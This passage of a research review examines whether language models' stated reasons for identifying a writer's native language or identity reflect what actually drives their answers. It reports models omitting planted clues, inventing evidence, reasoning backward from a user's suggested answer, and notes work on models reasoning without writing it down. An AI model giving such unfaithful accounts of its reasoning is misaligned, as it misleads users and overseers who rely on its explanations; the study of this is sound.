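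Counting admissions would also require deciding what qualifies as one. Suppose a model writes, "The signature suggests Spain, but I will disregard it," and then answers "Spanish" for an Italian speaker's essay. A keyword search would count this as an admission. Gema and colleagues would not, because they require the model to state that it is acting on the cue. Their rule is better for attribution, because a reader of that sentence would believe the signature had no effect.

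The prompt told the models to ignore names and cultural references, which probably made their explanations less likely to mention the signature. An explanation that cited María García would have shown that the model hadn't followed the instruction. The experiment therefore can't establish that these models are unable to report a signature's influence. Their explanations might mention it if the prompt allowed such evidence, or if someone asked about it afterwards. The problem still matters for forensic linguists, because a careful one would also tell the model to ignore names.

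Uluslu and colleagues present their experiment as a test of self-consistency, not of faithfulness. But they mention two ways, both from research on models' internal workings, that an explanation could fail to reflect how the model reached its answer. A salient clue may affect the answer through a shortcut that bypasses the rest of the analysis, or an instruction may change the explanation without correcting the biased decision behind it.

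The misleading clues may partly explain the invented rules. To defend "German" for an Italian speaker's essay, a model has to find German influence where there is probably none. A supporting clue avoids this problem because it names the writer's actual native language. Supporting signatures raised Llama 8B's TOEFL4 score from 72.7 to 97.8, so they corrected its answer for about a quarter of the essays. The explanations for those corrected answers could be sound and still leave out the signature.

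Clues that support the right answer matter most in practice, because most clues in real essays are of this kind. Evidence from another task suggests that explanations may be especially likely to omit them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Do such clues decide ordinary essays?

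The experiment shows that a planted clue can override the evidence of style and that the explanation may not mention the clue. It doesn't show that models classify unmodified essays by such clues. A model that follows a clue when one is present may still be able to classify by style without one, and few learners include anything as explicit as their language school's full address in a practice essay.

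Uluslu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the high scores on unmodified essays come from superficial clues rather than linguistic analysis. They argue that learner essays often contain names and cultural references that support the right answer, and the experiment shows how strongly these can affect a model. They also cite the high scores on Write & Improve, which memorisation is unlikely to explain, but good linguistic analysis would also produce high scores on new essays.

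Their own redaction results count against the strongest version of the claim. If names and places were responsible for the high scores, removing them from the unmodified essays should have lowered the scores considerably. It hardly did:

| Model | TOEFL4, original | TOEFL4, names removed | Write & Improve, original | Write & Improve, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 71.1 | 59.6 | 59.3 |
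| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.5 | 96.4 | 89.9 | 91.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 93.9 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 89.4 |

Uluslu, Gales and colleagues obtained high scores with names masked, which supports the same conclusion. But they used a different method of getting an answer from the model, so their scores are weak evidence about the reasons a model writes when asked directly.

The models' mistakes are weaker evidence that they relied on style. On unmodified essays, the directly prompted Llama 70B mostly confused French, Italian and Spanish with one another. Relying on linguistic traces would produce this pattern, because these languages are closely related and leave similar traces, whereas cultural references should separate Italy from Spain about as easily as from Germany. But the model made so few mistakes that the pattern could be partly chance, and three of the four languages are Romance languages, so even random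 mistakes would include some confusions among them.

Cultural content without names may still influence the answer. Redaction doesn't remove an essay's remarks about school systems, food and public holidays, and the stereotype results show that a single such remark can be enough to change the answer. The multi-agent system that Uluslu and colleagues built to exclude such content scored much lower on unmodified essays, and they consider its score more realistic. They also acknowledge that the system loses linguistic evidence when an essay has few errors, so the drop doesn't measure the share of answers that depended on culture.

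Planted clues are a narrow test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that most such experiments plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen in advance. It also describes unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue, in which a model may answer "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. The model can give a reasonable-looking argument for each answer.

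Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested models under more ordinary conditions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had a language model read job, loan and university applications and propose features that might influence a decision. It then wrote versions of each application with a given feature strengthened or removed. A feature counted as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions significantly and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

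In experiments on seven models, QwQ-32B invited candidates to interview 4 percentage points more often when their résumés showed greater ability in Spanish, and usually did not give this as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions, and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. The formality of the writing also affected decisions without being mentioned, so a feature of style can influence a model's decision while the model gives other reasons for it.

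These effects are tiny compared with those of the planted signatures. But Arcuschin and colleagues tested decisions about applicants, and religion is much less relevant to a loan than a clue to nationality is to native-language identification. The effect of natural cultural references in essays could therefore be much larger than 4 points. Researchers could measure it by replacing only those references, for example by changing "making my Abitur" to "making my final exam". This would remove the German examination but keep the German use of "making". If the model still answered "German", the reference to the examination was not necessary for its answer. If the model changed its answer, an explanation that cited only the verb had left out something the answer depended on.

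## Removing features: masked words, corrected errors and rewritten essays

Changing "making my Abitur" to "making my final exam" removes one clue from one essay. Two experiments on native-language identification removed far more clues. One replaced nearly all the content words with tags, and the other corrected or rewrote whole essays. Both experiments limit what a faithful explanation can leave out, although neither chose what to remove based on a model's explanation.

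### Masking the content words

Uluslu and Schneider tested how well Llama 3.1 identifies a writer's native language from structure alone. They used the masked TOEFL4 essays described earlier, in which tags such as N for noun replace the content words. One writer's "make products seem much better!" became "make N seem much J !". "Make" stayed because the list of words to keep includes some verbs that carry little meaning of their own. The prompt defined each tag.

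The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing among the four languages would give 25%.

| System | Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, zero-shot | original | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, zero-shot | masked | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with 16 worked examples | masked | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | original | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | masked | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on masked essays | masked | 89.2 |
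| Linear classifier, trained on sequences of one to three tags | tags | 76.2 |

Uluslu and Schneider take the fall from 96.5% to 55.2% as a sign that Llama relies heavily on vocabulary and content. It may have been recognising topics and cultural references, such as food and school systems. If so, its explanations of ordinary essays would be badly unfaithful whenever they cited only grammar.

But masking also removes a lot of linguistic evidence. "Estudent" becomes N, and so does "informations", because the tag doesn't distinguish singular from plural. "Related with reality" becomes something like "V with N", which keeps the preposition but hides the verb that makes it wrong. False friends disappear too, which Uluslu and Schneider give as one reason Llama had trouble telling the Romance languages apart. The masked text is also unlike almost anything in a language model's training data.

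The results after training suggest that unfamiliarity explains much of the fall. The 8B model did no better than guessing on masked essays before it was trained on them, and scored 89.2% afterwards. The masked essays therefore contained enough evidence to identify the writer's language in most cases, and the untrained 70B model failed to use it. The 8B model also scored 90.3% on masked essays from a different collection, ICLE, so it had not just learned the TOEFL topics. The linear classifier scored only 62.1% on the ICLE essays.

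So 55.2% measures how well Llama uses structure in a format it has hardly ever seen, which makes it a poor estimate of how well the model uses structure in an ordinary essay. A fairer test might replace each content word with another real word of the same class, as in "make tables seem much colder!" This would produce nonsense, but in familiar words.

Llama identified German speakers best and answered "Italian" too often in uncertain cases. Uluslu and Schneider mention that German speakers place "that" and use "make" and "do" in distinctive ways, which masking preserves. This seems a better explanation of the German result than their other suggestion, that seeing "German" among the options may have led the model to look for German features. The prompt listed the other three languages too, so the list of options can't be the whole reason.

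### Correcting the errors

Uluslu and colleagues studied edited essays that remained readable. They compared 450 Write & Improve essays, 50 for each of nine first languages, with four edited versions of each. Experts had already made minimal corrections for the published corpus, and an automatic system made a second set. GPT-4o mini produced two freer versions, one when asked to improve the grammar and fix the errors, and the other when asked to make the text sound natural and fluent without changing its meaning.

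The researchers masked the names of people and places in every version before asking the models for the writer's native language. The models chose from the nine languages and "Other". The last column shows the average probability GPT-4o gave to the correct language.

| Version of the essay | GPT-4o accuracy (%) | Qwen3.6-Plus accuracy (%) | GPT-4o's probability for the correct language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
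| Original | 88.9 | 75.6 | 86.0 |
| Minimal correction by experts | 85.1 | 65.6 | 79.4 |
| Minimal correction by software | 84.2 | 65.8 | 80.5 |
| Free correction by GPT-4o mini | 64.9 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 28.7 | 25.3 | 25.1 |

One sentence by a Hindi speaker shows what each stage removes. The original reads "I think doing job before the graduation always good for a student." The experts added "a" before "job" and "is" before "always". GPT-4o mini's free correction also changed "think" to "believe", "doing a job" to "working" and "good" to "beneficial". The paraphrase also changed "a student" to "students".

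Uluslu and colleagues see two traces of Hindi that remain after the expert correction. "Doing a job" follows the Hindi compound verb *naukri karna*, and they connect "for a student" with a Hindi tendency to refer to a whole class of people in the singular. They argue that once the errors are gone, models use such traces and the writer's cultural perspective.

This explanation is plausible, but it was written after the fact and needs the same tests as a model's. "For a student" is good English, and speakers of the other eight languages could easily write it. Nobody changed only "a student" to "students" to see whether GPT-4o's answer would change. GPT-4o also read the whole essay, so this sentence may have contributed nothing to its answer.

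A second Hindi speaker's essay would suit such a test better. GPT-4o answered "Hindi" for the original, the automatic minimal correction and the free correction, but "Chinese" for the paraphrase. In the sentences that Uluslu and colleagues print, the writer twice begins with "As we know", and the paraphrase keeps only one instance. An experimenter could delete the phrase from the freely corrected version and change nothing else.

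### What the corrected essays imply about explanations

In many of the explanations that Zhang and Salle collected, GPT-4 mainly cites misspellings and grammatical mistakes. If only such errors mattered, correcting them should have ruined the model's accuracy, but GPT-4o got 383 of the 450 essays right after experts corrected them, compared with about 400 before. Even if the corrected set included correct answers for all of the roughly 50 essays it had originally got wrong, it must have got at least about 333 essays right both times.

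For at least those 333 essays, then, something other than the corrected errors was enough to produce the same answer, and an explanation that listed only the errors would omit it. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3.6-Plus, which got about 340 originals and 295 corrected essays right. By the same arithmetic, at least 185 of its 340 correct answers (54%) and at most 87% stayed correct after the errors were fixed.

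The errors may still have had some influence, since GPT-4o's average probability for the correct language fell from 86.0% to 79.4% after the experts' corrections. The errors and the remaining features may also substitute for each other, as the misspelling and the calque did in the invented example of "estudent". A model could have relied mainly on a misspelling in the original and on a calque once the misspelling was gone. An explanation that cited the misspelling would then be incomplete but not false.

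A more basic limit of the experiment is that Uluslu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer with a single letter. They collected no explanations, so they could not compare a stated reason with the effect of removing the feature it cited. For the first Hindi speaker's essay, GPT-4o might have cited "doing a job" or the missing article. The results count only against explanations that mention nothing but errors.

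### What paraphrasing removes, and what it adds

The paraphrases also help decide between the two readings of the masking experiment. Masking removes most of an essay's content and keeps much of its structure, while paraphrasing is meant to do roughly the reverse. The paraphrases stayed fairly close in meaning to the corrected essays (a similarity score of 0.847 out of 1). If GPT-4o had identified writers mainly by what they wrote about, it should have done nearly as well on the paraphrases, but it got at most 129 of them right.

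So for these essays, with names masked, most correct answers seem to have depended on wording. The content may still explain why accuracy remained well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different models and essays, and because a paraphrase can blur a cultural detail without changing the general meaning. Paraphrasing gives less protection when a model can recognise the individual writer. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing was only a partial defence in such cases, because clues in the content remain.

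Paraphrasing is an imprecise way to find out which features mattered, though, because the rewriting model adds its own style. The originals differed from the experts' versions by 13 words per 100, GPT-4o mini's free corrections by about 26, and its paraphrases by about 54. When an answer changes after a paraphrase, the cause could be something the paraphrase introduced.

Utami and Sasano found signs of this in academic abstracts. They had three models rewrite the abstracts, with prompts ranging from light proofreading to fully improving the fluency, and never let a model classify text that it had rewritten. On abstracts from 2015 and earlier, rewriting lowered the macro-F1 of their two trained classifiers from about 72 to between 37 and 57, depending on the classifier and the rewriter.

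The wrong answers fell disproportionately on two labels, "Korean" and "American English". After GPT-4o rewrote these abstracts, a classifier based on Qwen3 still labelled 77% of the Korean authors' abstracts "Korean", about the same as before. But the share of its "Korean" answers that were right fell from 81% to 45%, because it now gave that label to many other authors' abstracts too. American English showed the same pattern. The rewritten prose apparently contained something that the classifier associated with those two groups, whoever had written the original.

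Minimal corrections are therefore better evidence about stated reasons than paraphrases are. They change few words, and an experimenter can list every change.

### Recognising a language instead of analysing it

If models don't need the errors they cite, they may be identifying the writer's background as a whole and then retrieving learned information about it. Uluslu and Schneider raised this possibility when they compared Llama's explanations to document retrieval. A November 2026 study of a related task found models doing something similar.

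In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) gave models sentences in an unnamed language with their English translations and asked about one feature of its grammar. In Hausa, for example, "three months" is *watanni uku*, literally "months three", so a model could line up the words and infer that the number follows the noun. The questions covered 22 features in 195 languages.

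From 16 sentences paired with translations, Google's Gemma 4 correctly named 66% of the languages, Qwen3.6 59% and GPT-5.6 Luna 80%. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences, the accuracy of the two open models, Gemma and Qwen, fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points with up to 128 pairs. A model that worked out the grammar by comparing sentences with their translations should have done much worse.

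The models' written reasoning showed little sign of this. Depending on the model, 79% to 92% of answers quoted at least one sentence from the material with 128 correctly matched pairs, and 80% to 94% did with shuffled pairs. Gemma pointed out the mismatch in 3.5% of its answers and Luna in 0.2%. Qwen did so in 33%, but its accuracy was no different.

Gemma was asked whether Mískito, a language of Central America, marks plurals on the noun. It quoted *niks munia* as the translation of "issues", but the phrase came from an unrelated line about a recipe's ingredients. Gemma's answer about plurals was still right. This resembles Llama's use of "an" as an example of a missing article, except that here the experimenters know that the quoted evidence could not have supported the claim.

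### Hiding the language with a cipher

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the unnamed language unrecognisable by replacing its letters. They replaced vowels with other vowels and consonants with other consonants, so the text still looked like a language. They replaced accents separately, because most languages written in the Latin alphabet have a unique set of accented letters. When an earlier version only shuffled each language's own letters, Qwen still recognised some languages from their accents.

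The cipher worked on 127 languages written in the Latin alphabet. Gemma could no longer name any of them, Qwen named at most 0.8%, and Luna named 3% to 4%. The table shows the open models' accuracy on the grammar questions with 128 sentence pairs. It shows separately 15 languages that none of the models could identify even in ordinary spelling. The second column gives the score for always choosing the most common answer among the world's languages.

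| Languages | Most common answer | Gemma: ordinary spelling | Gemma: cipher | Qwen: ordinary spelling | Qwen: cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 that at least one model could identify | 60.3 | 79.8 | 64.6 | 77.5 | 63.0 |
| 15 that none could identify | 67.6 | 69.5 | 61.4 | 70.1 | 62.6 |

On the 112 languages, the cipher removed most of the models' advantage over always giving the most common answer. Gemma lost 15.2 points on those languages, but it also lost 8.1 on the 15 that it could not have named anyway. Zhang and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the drop has a cause other than the loss of recall. The cipher may make text harder to process or hide word forms that hint at a language's family.

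The masking experiment has no comparable control. Some of Llama's 41-point drop on masked essays must come from the difficulty of reading strange text, but how much is unknown.

Under the cipher, the translations did matter. With 128 pairs, shuffling them lowered Gemma's score by 5.3 points and Qwen's by 6.1. But the models mostly treated the hidden language as if it worked like the language of the translations. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the English translations with Japanese ones, since Japanese puts the verb last. Gemma then wrongly classified 74% of the languages that don't put the verb last as verb-final, compared with 15% when it had no translations.

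The grammar task only partly resembles native-language identification. Learner essays are in English, and naming the writer's first language is the task itself, not a shortcut to the answer as it is in the grammar task. Recognizing the language also doesn't fully explain the grammar results, because the sentences improved Gemma's answers even about languages it couldn't name. But the study shows that current models can quote a text as evidence for a grammatical claim that they didn't derive from it.

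### The missing experiment

A direct test would remove from each text exactly the features the model named in its explanation, then ask the model again. Uluslu and Schneider left this kind of test to future work. Searches of preprints turned up no study that has run it on native-language identification or any other stylistic attribution. The closest test is by Desai and colleagues, who changed the dates in texts because a model sometimes cited them in its explanations.

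The Write & Improve corpus would make the experiment fairly cheap, because a program can use the annotators' corrections to fix any selection of errors and leave the others in place. The experimenter would first ask the model for an answer and a list of reasons, each with an exact quotation, and discard any quotation that does not occur in the essay. The model would then answer again for these versions of the essay:

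| Version | What the experimenter changes | What a faithful explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Named features removed | Only the features in the explanation | A large fall in the probability of the original answer |
| Other features removed | The same number of features that the explanation did not name | A small fall |
| Only named features left | Every other error and cultural reference | A small fall |

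The last version improves on the usual test of sufficiency, because the model would still read a complete and normal-looking essay.

Suppose an essay contains ten marked errors and the explanation names three. The experimenter can correct each of the 120 possible sets of three, record the fall in log-probability, and see where the named set ranks. If the explanation is unrelated to which errors mattered, the named set is equally likely to rank anywhere. Its average percentile over 450 such essays would then fall within about 3 points of 50 in 95% of experiments. An average at the 80th percentile would be strong evidence that the explanations identify influential errors.

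The number of essays matters because the effects will often be small. Correcting all the errors lowered the average probability GPT-4o assigned to the correct language by only 6.6 points, so correcting three errors may hardly change it.

As in the prediction tests, explanations could do well here just by being sound. The experimenter should therefore use the same control as Mayne and colleagues, and repeat the ranking with reasons from a different model that gave the same answer. If those reasons do equally well, the test gives no evidence that the original model has special access to its own decision.

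The method of removal also needs a check. *ICE* (2026) tested methods that rank words by importance, both by deleting words and by replacing them. Deletion made the rankings look more faithful than replacement did on short film reviews, but less faithful on long ones for most models. For learner essays, the experimenter could compare corrections with the typing slips suggested earlier. A result that appeared with only one of these edits would be doubtful. *ICE* also found almost no correlation between faithfulness and agreement with human judgements in three models, so a linguist's approval of the reasons could not replace the experiment.

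An experimenter could also ask the model for new reasons after each edit. Suppose a model cites three misspellings, the experimenter corrects them, and the model answers "Spanish" again but now cites three prepositions. Perhaps the prepositions supported the answer all along, or perhaps the model produces new reasons for any answer it has already given. The expert-corrected essays could help distinguish these explanations, since few errors remain in them. If a model still listed errors at the same rate, it would have to be inventing most of them.

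The test could not check some reasons. No small edit removes "long, complex sentences" or restores a phrase that the writer never uses, and rewriting the essay to change such a feature would alter too much else. The experimenter would have to count these reasons separately, and a model that gave mostly such reasons would remain largely untested.

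## Token probabilities and internal activations

Some stated reasons, such as "long, complex sentences", cannot be tested with a small edit. For these, an experimenter can leave the essay unedited and measure how the language model's token probabilities for each word change with the writer's supposed first language.

### Scoring the essay under each language

Uluslu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the writer's first language and measured how well it then predicted the essay, rather than asking it to identify the language from the essay.

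They put the sentence "An English learner whose first language is Spanish wrote the following text" before the essay. At each token, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, given the prefix and everything the writer has written so far. The score for Spanish is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the essay's tokens:

score(L) = Σ log P(token t | prefix naming L, tokens before t)

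They then repeated this with every other candidate language in the prefix and chose the language with the highest score.

The phrase "being on the risk" can serve as a small example, with invented probabilities for the three words after "being":

| Word | Spanish prefix | French prefix | German prefix | Log-probability, Spanish minus French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.69 |
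| the | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.00 |
| risk | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.41 |
| Score (sum of logs) | −9.54 | −10.64 | −11.33 | 1.10 |

The answer is "Spanish". All the scores are low because any particular phrase is improbable, but only the differences matter. The difference of 1.10 between Spanish and French is a log-likelihood ratio, so the phrase is three times as probable under the Spanish prefix as under the French one.

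These differences add up quickly. If a 350-word text favoured Spanish over French by an average of only 0.02 per word, the total would be 7, a ratio of about 1,100 to 1. That ratio is only as reliable as the model's probabilities. Before a forensic linguist could rely on it, someone would have to check, on essays whose writers are known, how often ratios of that size point to the wrong language.

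Llama 3.1 70B's scores of 96.0% on nine of the TOEFL11 languages and 92.0% on Write & Improve came from this method. The method also reached 84.1% on automatic transcripts of 270 spoken English tests by speakers of six languages. For the transcripts, the researchers had to change the prefix to describe a learner's speech, because the original wording gave poor results. The prefix is therefore another thing that an experimenter could tune to a test set.

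These scores are slightly higher than the best earlier ones, which came from prompting OpenAI's models. The margin is 14 essays out of 450 on Write & Improve and two transcripts out of 270 on speech. The comparison with Llama's direct answers is more informative, because prefix scoring did better on all three collections, with both the 8B and the 70B model, and at every length from the first 50 words to the full text. On full texts, the 8B model was about half as accurate when asked directly as it was with prefix scoring. With prefix scoring, it matched or beat the directly prompted 70B model on Write & Improve and on speech.

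### Evidence that the direct answers leave unused

If a model's probabilities were consistent with one another, the two methods would agree. By Bayes' rule,

P(L | essay) = P(essay | L) × P(L) ÷ Σ P(essay | K) × P(K)

where the sum runs over all the candidate languages K. When the candidates are equally likely beforehand, as in these balanced test sets, the language that makes the essay most probable is also the most probable language. In the example above, the probabilities would be 67% for Spanish, 22% for French and 11% for German. Llama's direct answers are much worse than this calculation would make them, so the model has usable evidence about first languages that it does not fully use when someone asks.

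Differences in method may explain part of the gap. A directly prompted model can favour some labels regardless of the essay, and prefix scoring removes that preference by treating all candidates as equally likely. The direct prompt also required an immediate answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning first. The researchers write that the model chose among the candidate languages, but the prompt they print doesn't list any. If the model was free to name a language outside the candidate set, such as Portuguese, it could make errors that prefix scoring rules out.

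The evidence also need not be linguistic. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats the probability of a sentence as a product of its message and whether it is grammatical. Prefix scoring keeps the sentence fixed, but naming a language may change the probability the model assigns to the topic as well as to the wording. For example, a prefix naming German could make a remark about returning bottles more probable, and masking names and places would leave that remark unchanged.

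### Word-by-word scores and stated reasons

Because the score is a sum, anyone with access to the probabilities can see how much each word contributed. Uluslu and colleagues did this for one sentence from a Turkish speaker's essay, using the 8B model. They compared each word's log-probability with its average across the nine prefixes. Under the Turkish prefix, an unidiomatic use of "mingle" was 0.33 above its average, or about 1.4 times as probable as under a typical prefix. They don't explain why the word should suggest Turkish, and they leave what generally drives the scores to future work.

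Comparing with the average can mislead. In the "being on the risk" example, "risk" is 0.50 above the average under the Spanish prefix, but also 0.10 above it under the French one. A claim that the writer is Spanish rather than French should be based on the difference between the values under those two prefixes, which is in the last column of the table. In that column, "the" has no weight, which is consistent with *estar en riesgo* having no article.

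A researcher could compare this breakdown with a model's stated reasons. The model would first explain its answer with exact quotations. The researcher would then add up how much each quoted word favors the chosen language over its closest rival, and check whether the total is higher than for other phrases of the same length. This would take far less work than editing hundreds of essays. It would also cover some evidence that a model can't quote, such as the missing article in "my father is engineer", which shows up as a higher probability for "engineer" straight after "is".

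The breakdown could also show that any short list of reasons would leave out most of the evidence. If most of the total came from hundreds of words contributing 0.02 each, even three well-chosen quotations would account for only a small part of it. Nobody has published such figures for whole essays.

Each probability depends on the words before it. After reading "estudent", the model may expect more Spanish-looking spellings under any prefix, so the Spanish prefix then raises the probability of "espeak" by less. The first instance of a habit therefore gets more credit than later ones, even if they are equally good evidence.

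A more serious limitation is that the breakdown explains the prefix score, and the model may reach a prompted answer in a different way. Suppose prefix scoring gets 80 essays out of 100 right and direct prompting gets 40. The two methods then give different answers for at least 40 essays, and the breakdown cannot explain the direct answers for those. Even where the answers agree, the model may have reached them differently. If the quoted words contribute nothing to the prefix score, the stated reason conflicts with the model's own statistics about how learners write, but the researcher would still have to change the quoted words and ask again to show that the reason is unfaithful.

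The comparison would be especially useful for features missing from textbooks, such as Korean speakers' frequent use of "However". If a Korean prefix raised the probability of "However", but the model's explanations of its "Korean" answers never included the word, they would omit something the model had learned.

### What models say about grammar and what they predict

No study has compared word-level scores with stated reasons in native-language identification, but Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made a similar comparison for grammar in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They gave 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, pairs of sentences that differ in one feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. They measured each model's preference both by the difference between the sentences' log-probabilities and by its responses to questions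 such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

The models did well by both measures, so they understood the questions. But the two measures often gave different answers about which sentence was better, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when judged by their probabilities, while larger models were more accurate when asked directly. So Llama 3.1 70B's poorer direct answers about first languages don't reflect a general rule that large models are less accurate when asked directly.

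The researchers then tested whether a model has special access to its own probabilities. If it does, its statements should predict its own probabilities better than they predict another model's. That comparison is unfair when the other model is very different, since a model always resembles itself most. So the researchers included very similar models, such as versions of the same model that started training from different random values, and controlled statistically for how similar each pair of models was.

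They found no sign that models have special access to their own probabilities. On the 294 sentence pairs that produced some disagreement, the correlation between statements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's statements predicted a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well as its own. The result was the same on a simpler task, choosing the better next word, and in an analysis restricted to the largest models.

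This control is also relevant to the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations over an unrelated model's. Some of that advantage could exist because unrelated models have learned different things. Explanations from a nearly identical model would be a stricter comparison.

For stylistic attribution, the results suggest that a model's statement about what Spanish speakers write may draw on different information from its predictions of what they write. This would fit GPT-4's explanations, which often picked out a relevant phrase but gave a bad rule for it. But Song and colleagues tested grammar, not first languages, and they allow that larger closed models might do better. Probabilities also don't fully measure what a model has learned. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes, small classifiers trained on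 a model's internal activations, distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's probabilities do, and that the two measures correlate only moderately. A statement that disagrees with the model's probabilities could therefore still agree with other information inside the model.

### Tracing the computation behind an answer

Parcalabescu and Frank objected that comparing outputs can't show whether the same internal process produced an answer and its explanation. A few studies have looked at the process itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model in which much of the computation is done by 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret than the model's neurons. Many features represent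 a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. The researchers traced which features led to which, then checked the result by suppressing those features in the original model.

The researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel pathways. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is a correct way to add 36 and 59, so the explanation is sound, but the model didn't use that method.

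Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no description of its own method. The same could easily happen when a model identifies a writer's first language. It can learn how people explain the English of Spanish speakers from grammar books, and what that English looks like from millions of pages Spanish speakers have written.

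In a second case, closer to the planted clues, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The trace shows that it got 0.8 by working backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features involved, the model moved away from 0.8, and when they changed the suggested answer, its working changed to match. With an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root, and a wrong suggestion did not change its final answer. The German influences that models invented for Italian speakers' essays may have come from similar backward reasoning, but nobody has traced how the models produced them.

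At least one explanation was consistent with the model's internal activations. In a medical example, the model read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and suggested asking about disturbed vision. It explained that her symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before it answered, although the prompt never used the word. Suppressing them changed the suggestion to a symptom of gallbladder disease. This is perhaps the best available analogy for native-language identification, which also infers a hidden cause from scattered signs. The trace also showed that the pregnancy counted most, followed by the blood pressure. The explanation left out this ranking.

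These cases show that both kinds of explanation occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues chose them from the prompts where their method succeeded, and they report that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also couldn't show why the model paid attention to the user's suggestion. A learner's essay would be harder to study than any of these prompts, because its evidence may be spread over hundreds of words.

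### Information that is present but unused

A probe may detect missing articles in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use them. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, give a good reason not to treat a probe's success as evidence of use. They studied encoders, which turn a passage into lists of numbers for comparison and do not write text. The task was to recognise passages by the same authors in a collection of scholarly papers.

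The models shared the same starting network, training data and training objective, and differed only in how they compared two passages. One averaged the numbers for all the tokens before comparing. Another, called late interaction, compared the passages token by token. Late interaction found 48.5% of the matching passages within its top 20 results, compared with 12.1% for averaging.

Yet probes could recover stylistic features such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of "the" equally well from every model. For average word length, the best probes explained 57.5% to 58% of the variation for every model, including a general-purpose encoder not trained on authorship. Since the features were available in every model, the fourfold difference in performance must have come largely from something else, most likely how the models used them.

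The researchers also tried to locate where each model's decision forms. They ran a passage by the wrong authors through the encoder, replaced its activations at one layer with those from a passage by the right authors, and checked whether the model now favoured the right authors. By their criterion, this worked from layer 10 in the averaging model and from layer 16 in the late-interaction model. These layer numbers may be unreliable. Replacing all the activations at any layer should reproduce the right passage's score exactly, so the replacement was presumably partial, but the description of the method does not specify how. The test also used only 148 sets of passages and one type of network. The comparison between the probes and the retrieval scores does not depend on this test.

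### No such study of first languages

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that traces native-language identification inside a generative model. The closest is *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026), in which small models were the language learners. The researchers trained each version of GPT-2 on one of 15 first languages and introduced English at different points in training. The closer the first language was to English, the more its grammar-related neurons overlapped with those for English. Placing a first-language translation before an English sentence affected which English constructions the model preferred. When the researchers disabled parts of the network, the results indicated that attention in the deeper layers carried this influence.

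These models show cross-linguistic influence in their own English but do not detect it in other people's. They still raise a question about prefix scoring. Naming Spanish in the prefix might make the model apply Spanish grammar when predicting English, or it might only make the model use what it has learned about Spanish speakers' typical mistakes. Disabling the neurons that handle Spanish grammar and checking whether the scores get worse would help to decide between the two.

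For studying explanations, the more useful experiment would track a model's internal estimate of the writer's first language as it reads the essay. A probe could show whether the estimate for Spanish rises at the misspelling "estudent" or at the mention of "Madrid". The model may not use an estimate that the probe can read, so the researcher would then suppress the estimate and see whether the answer changes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing it down, so written reasoning may become a poorer substitute for these experiments.

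## Current models naming authors: what their explanations show

A model that names an author has to choose among everyone who writes, rather than among eleven first languages. Earlier models could name famous authors but struggled with less popular ones. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised her as the author of several unpublished texts, though the reasons it gave were much worse than its answers.

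### Writers who tested models on themselves

Piper describes the tests in her article for The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft column about a foreign television series. It also identified her as the author of a report on a pupil's schoolwork, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. A friend ran the tests on another computer and got the same result, so the model probably did not rely on information from Piper's account.

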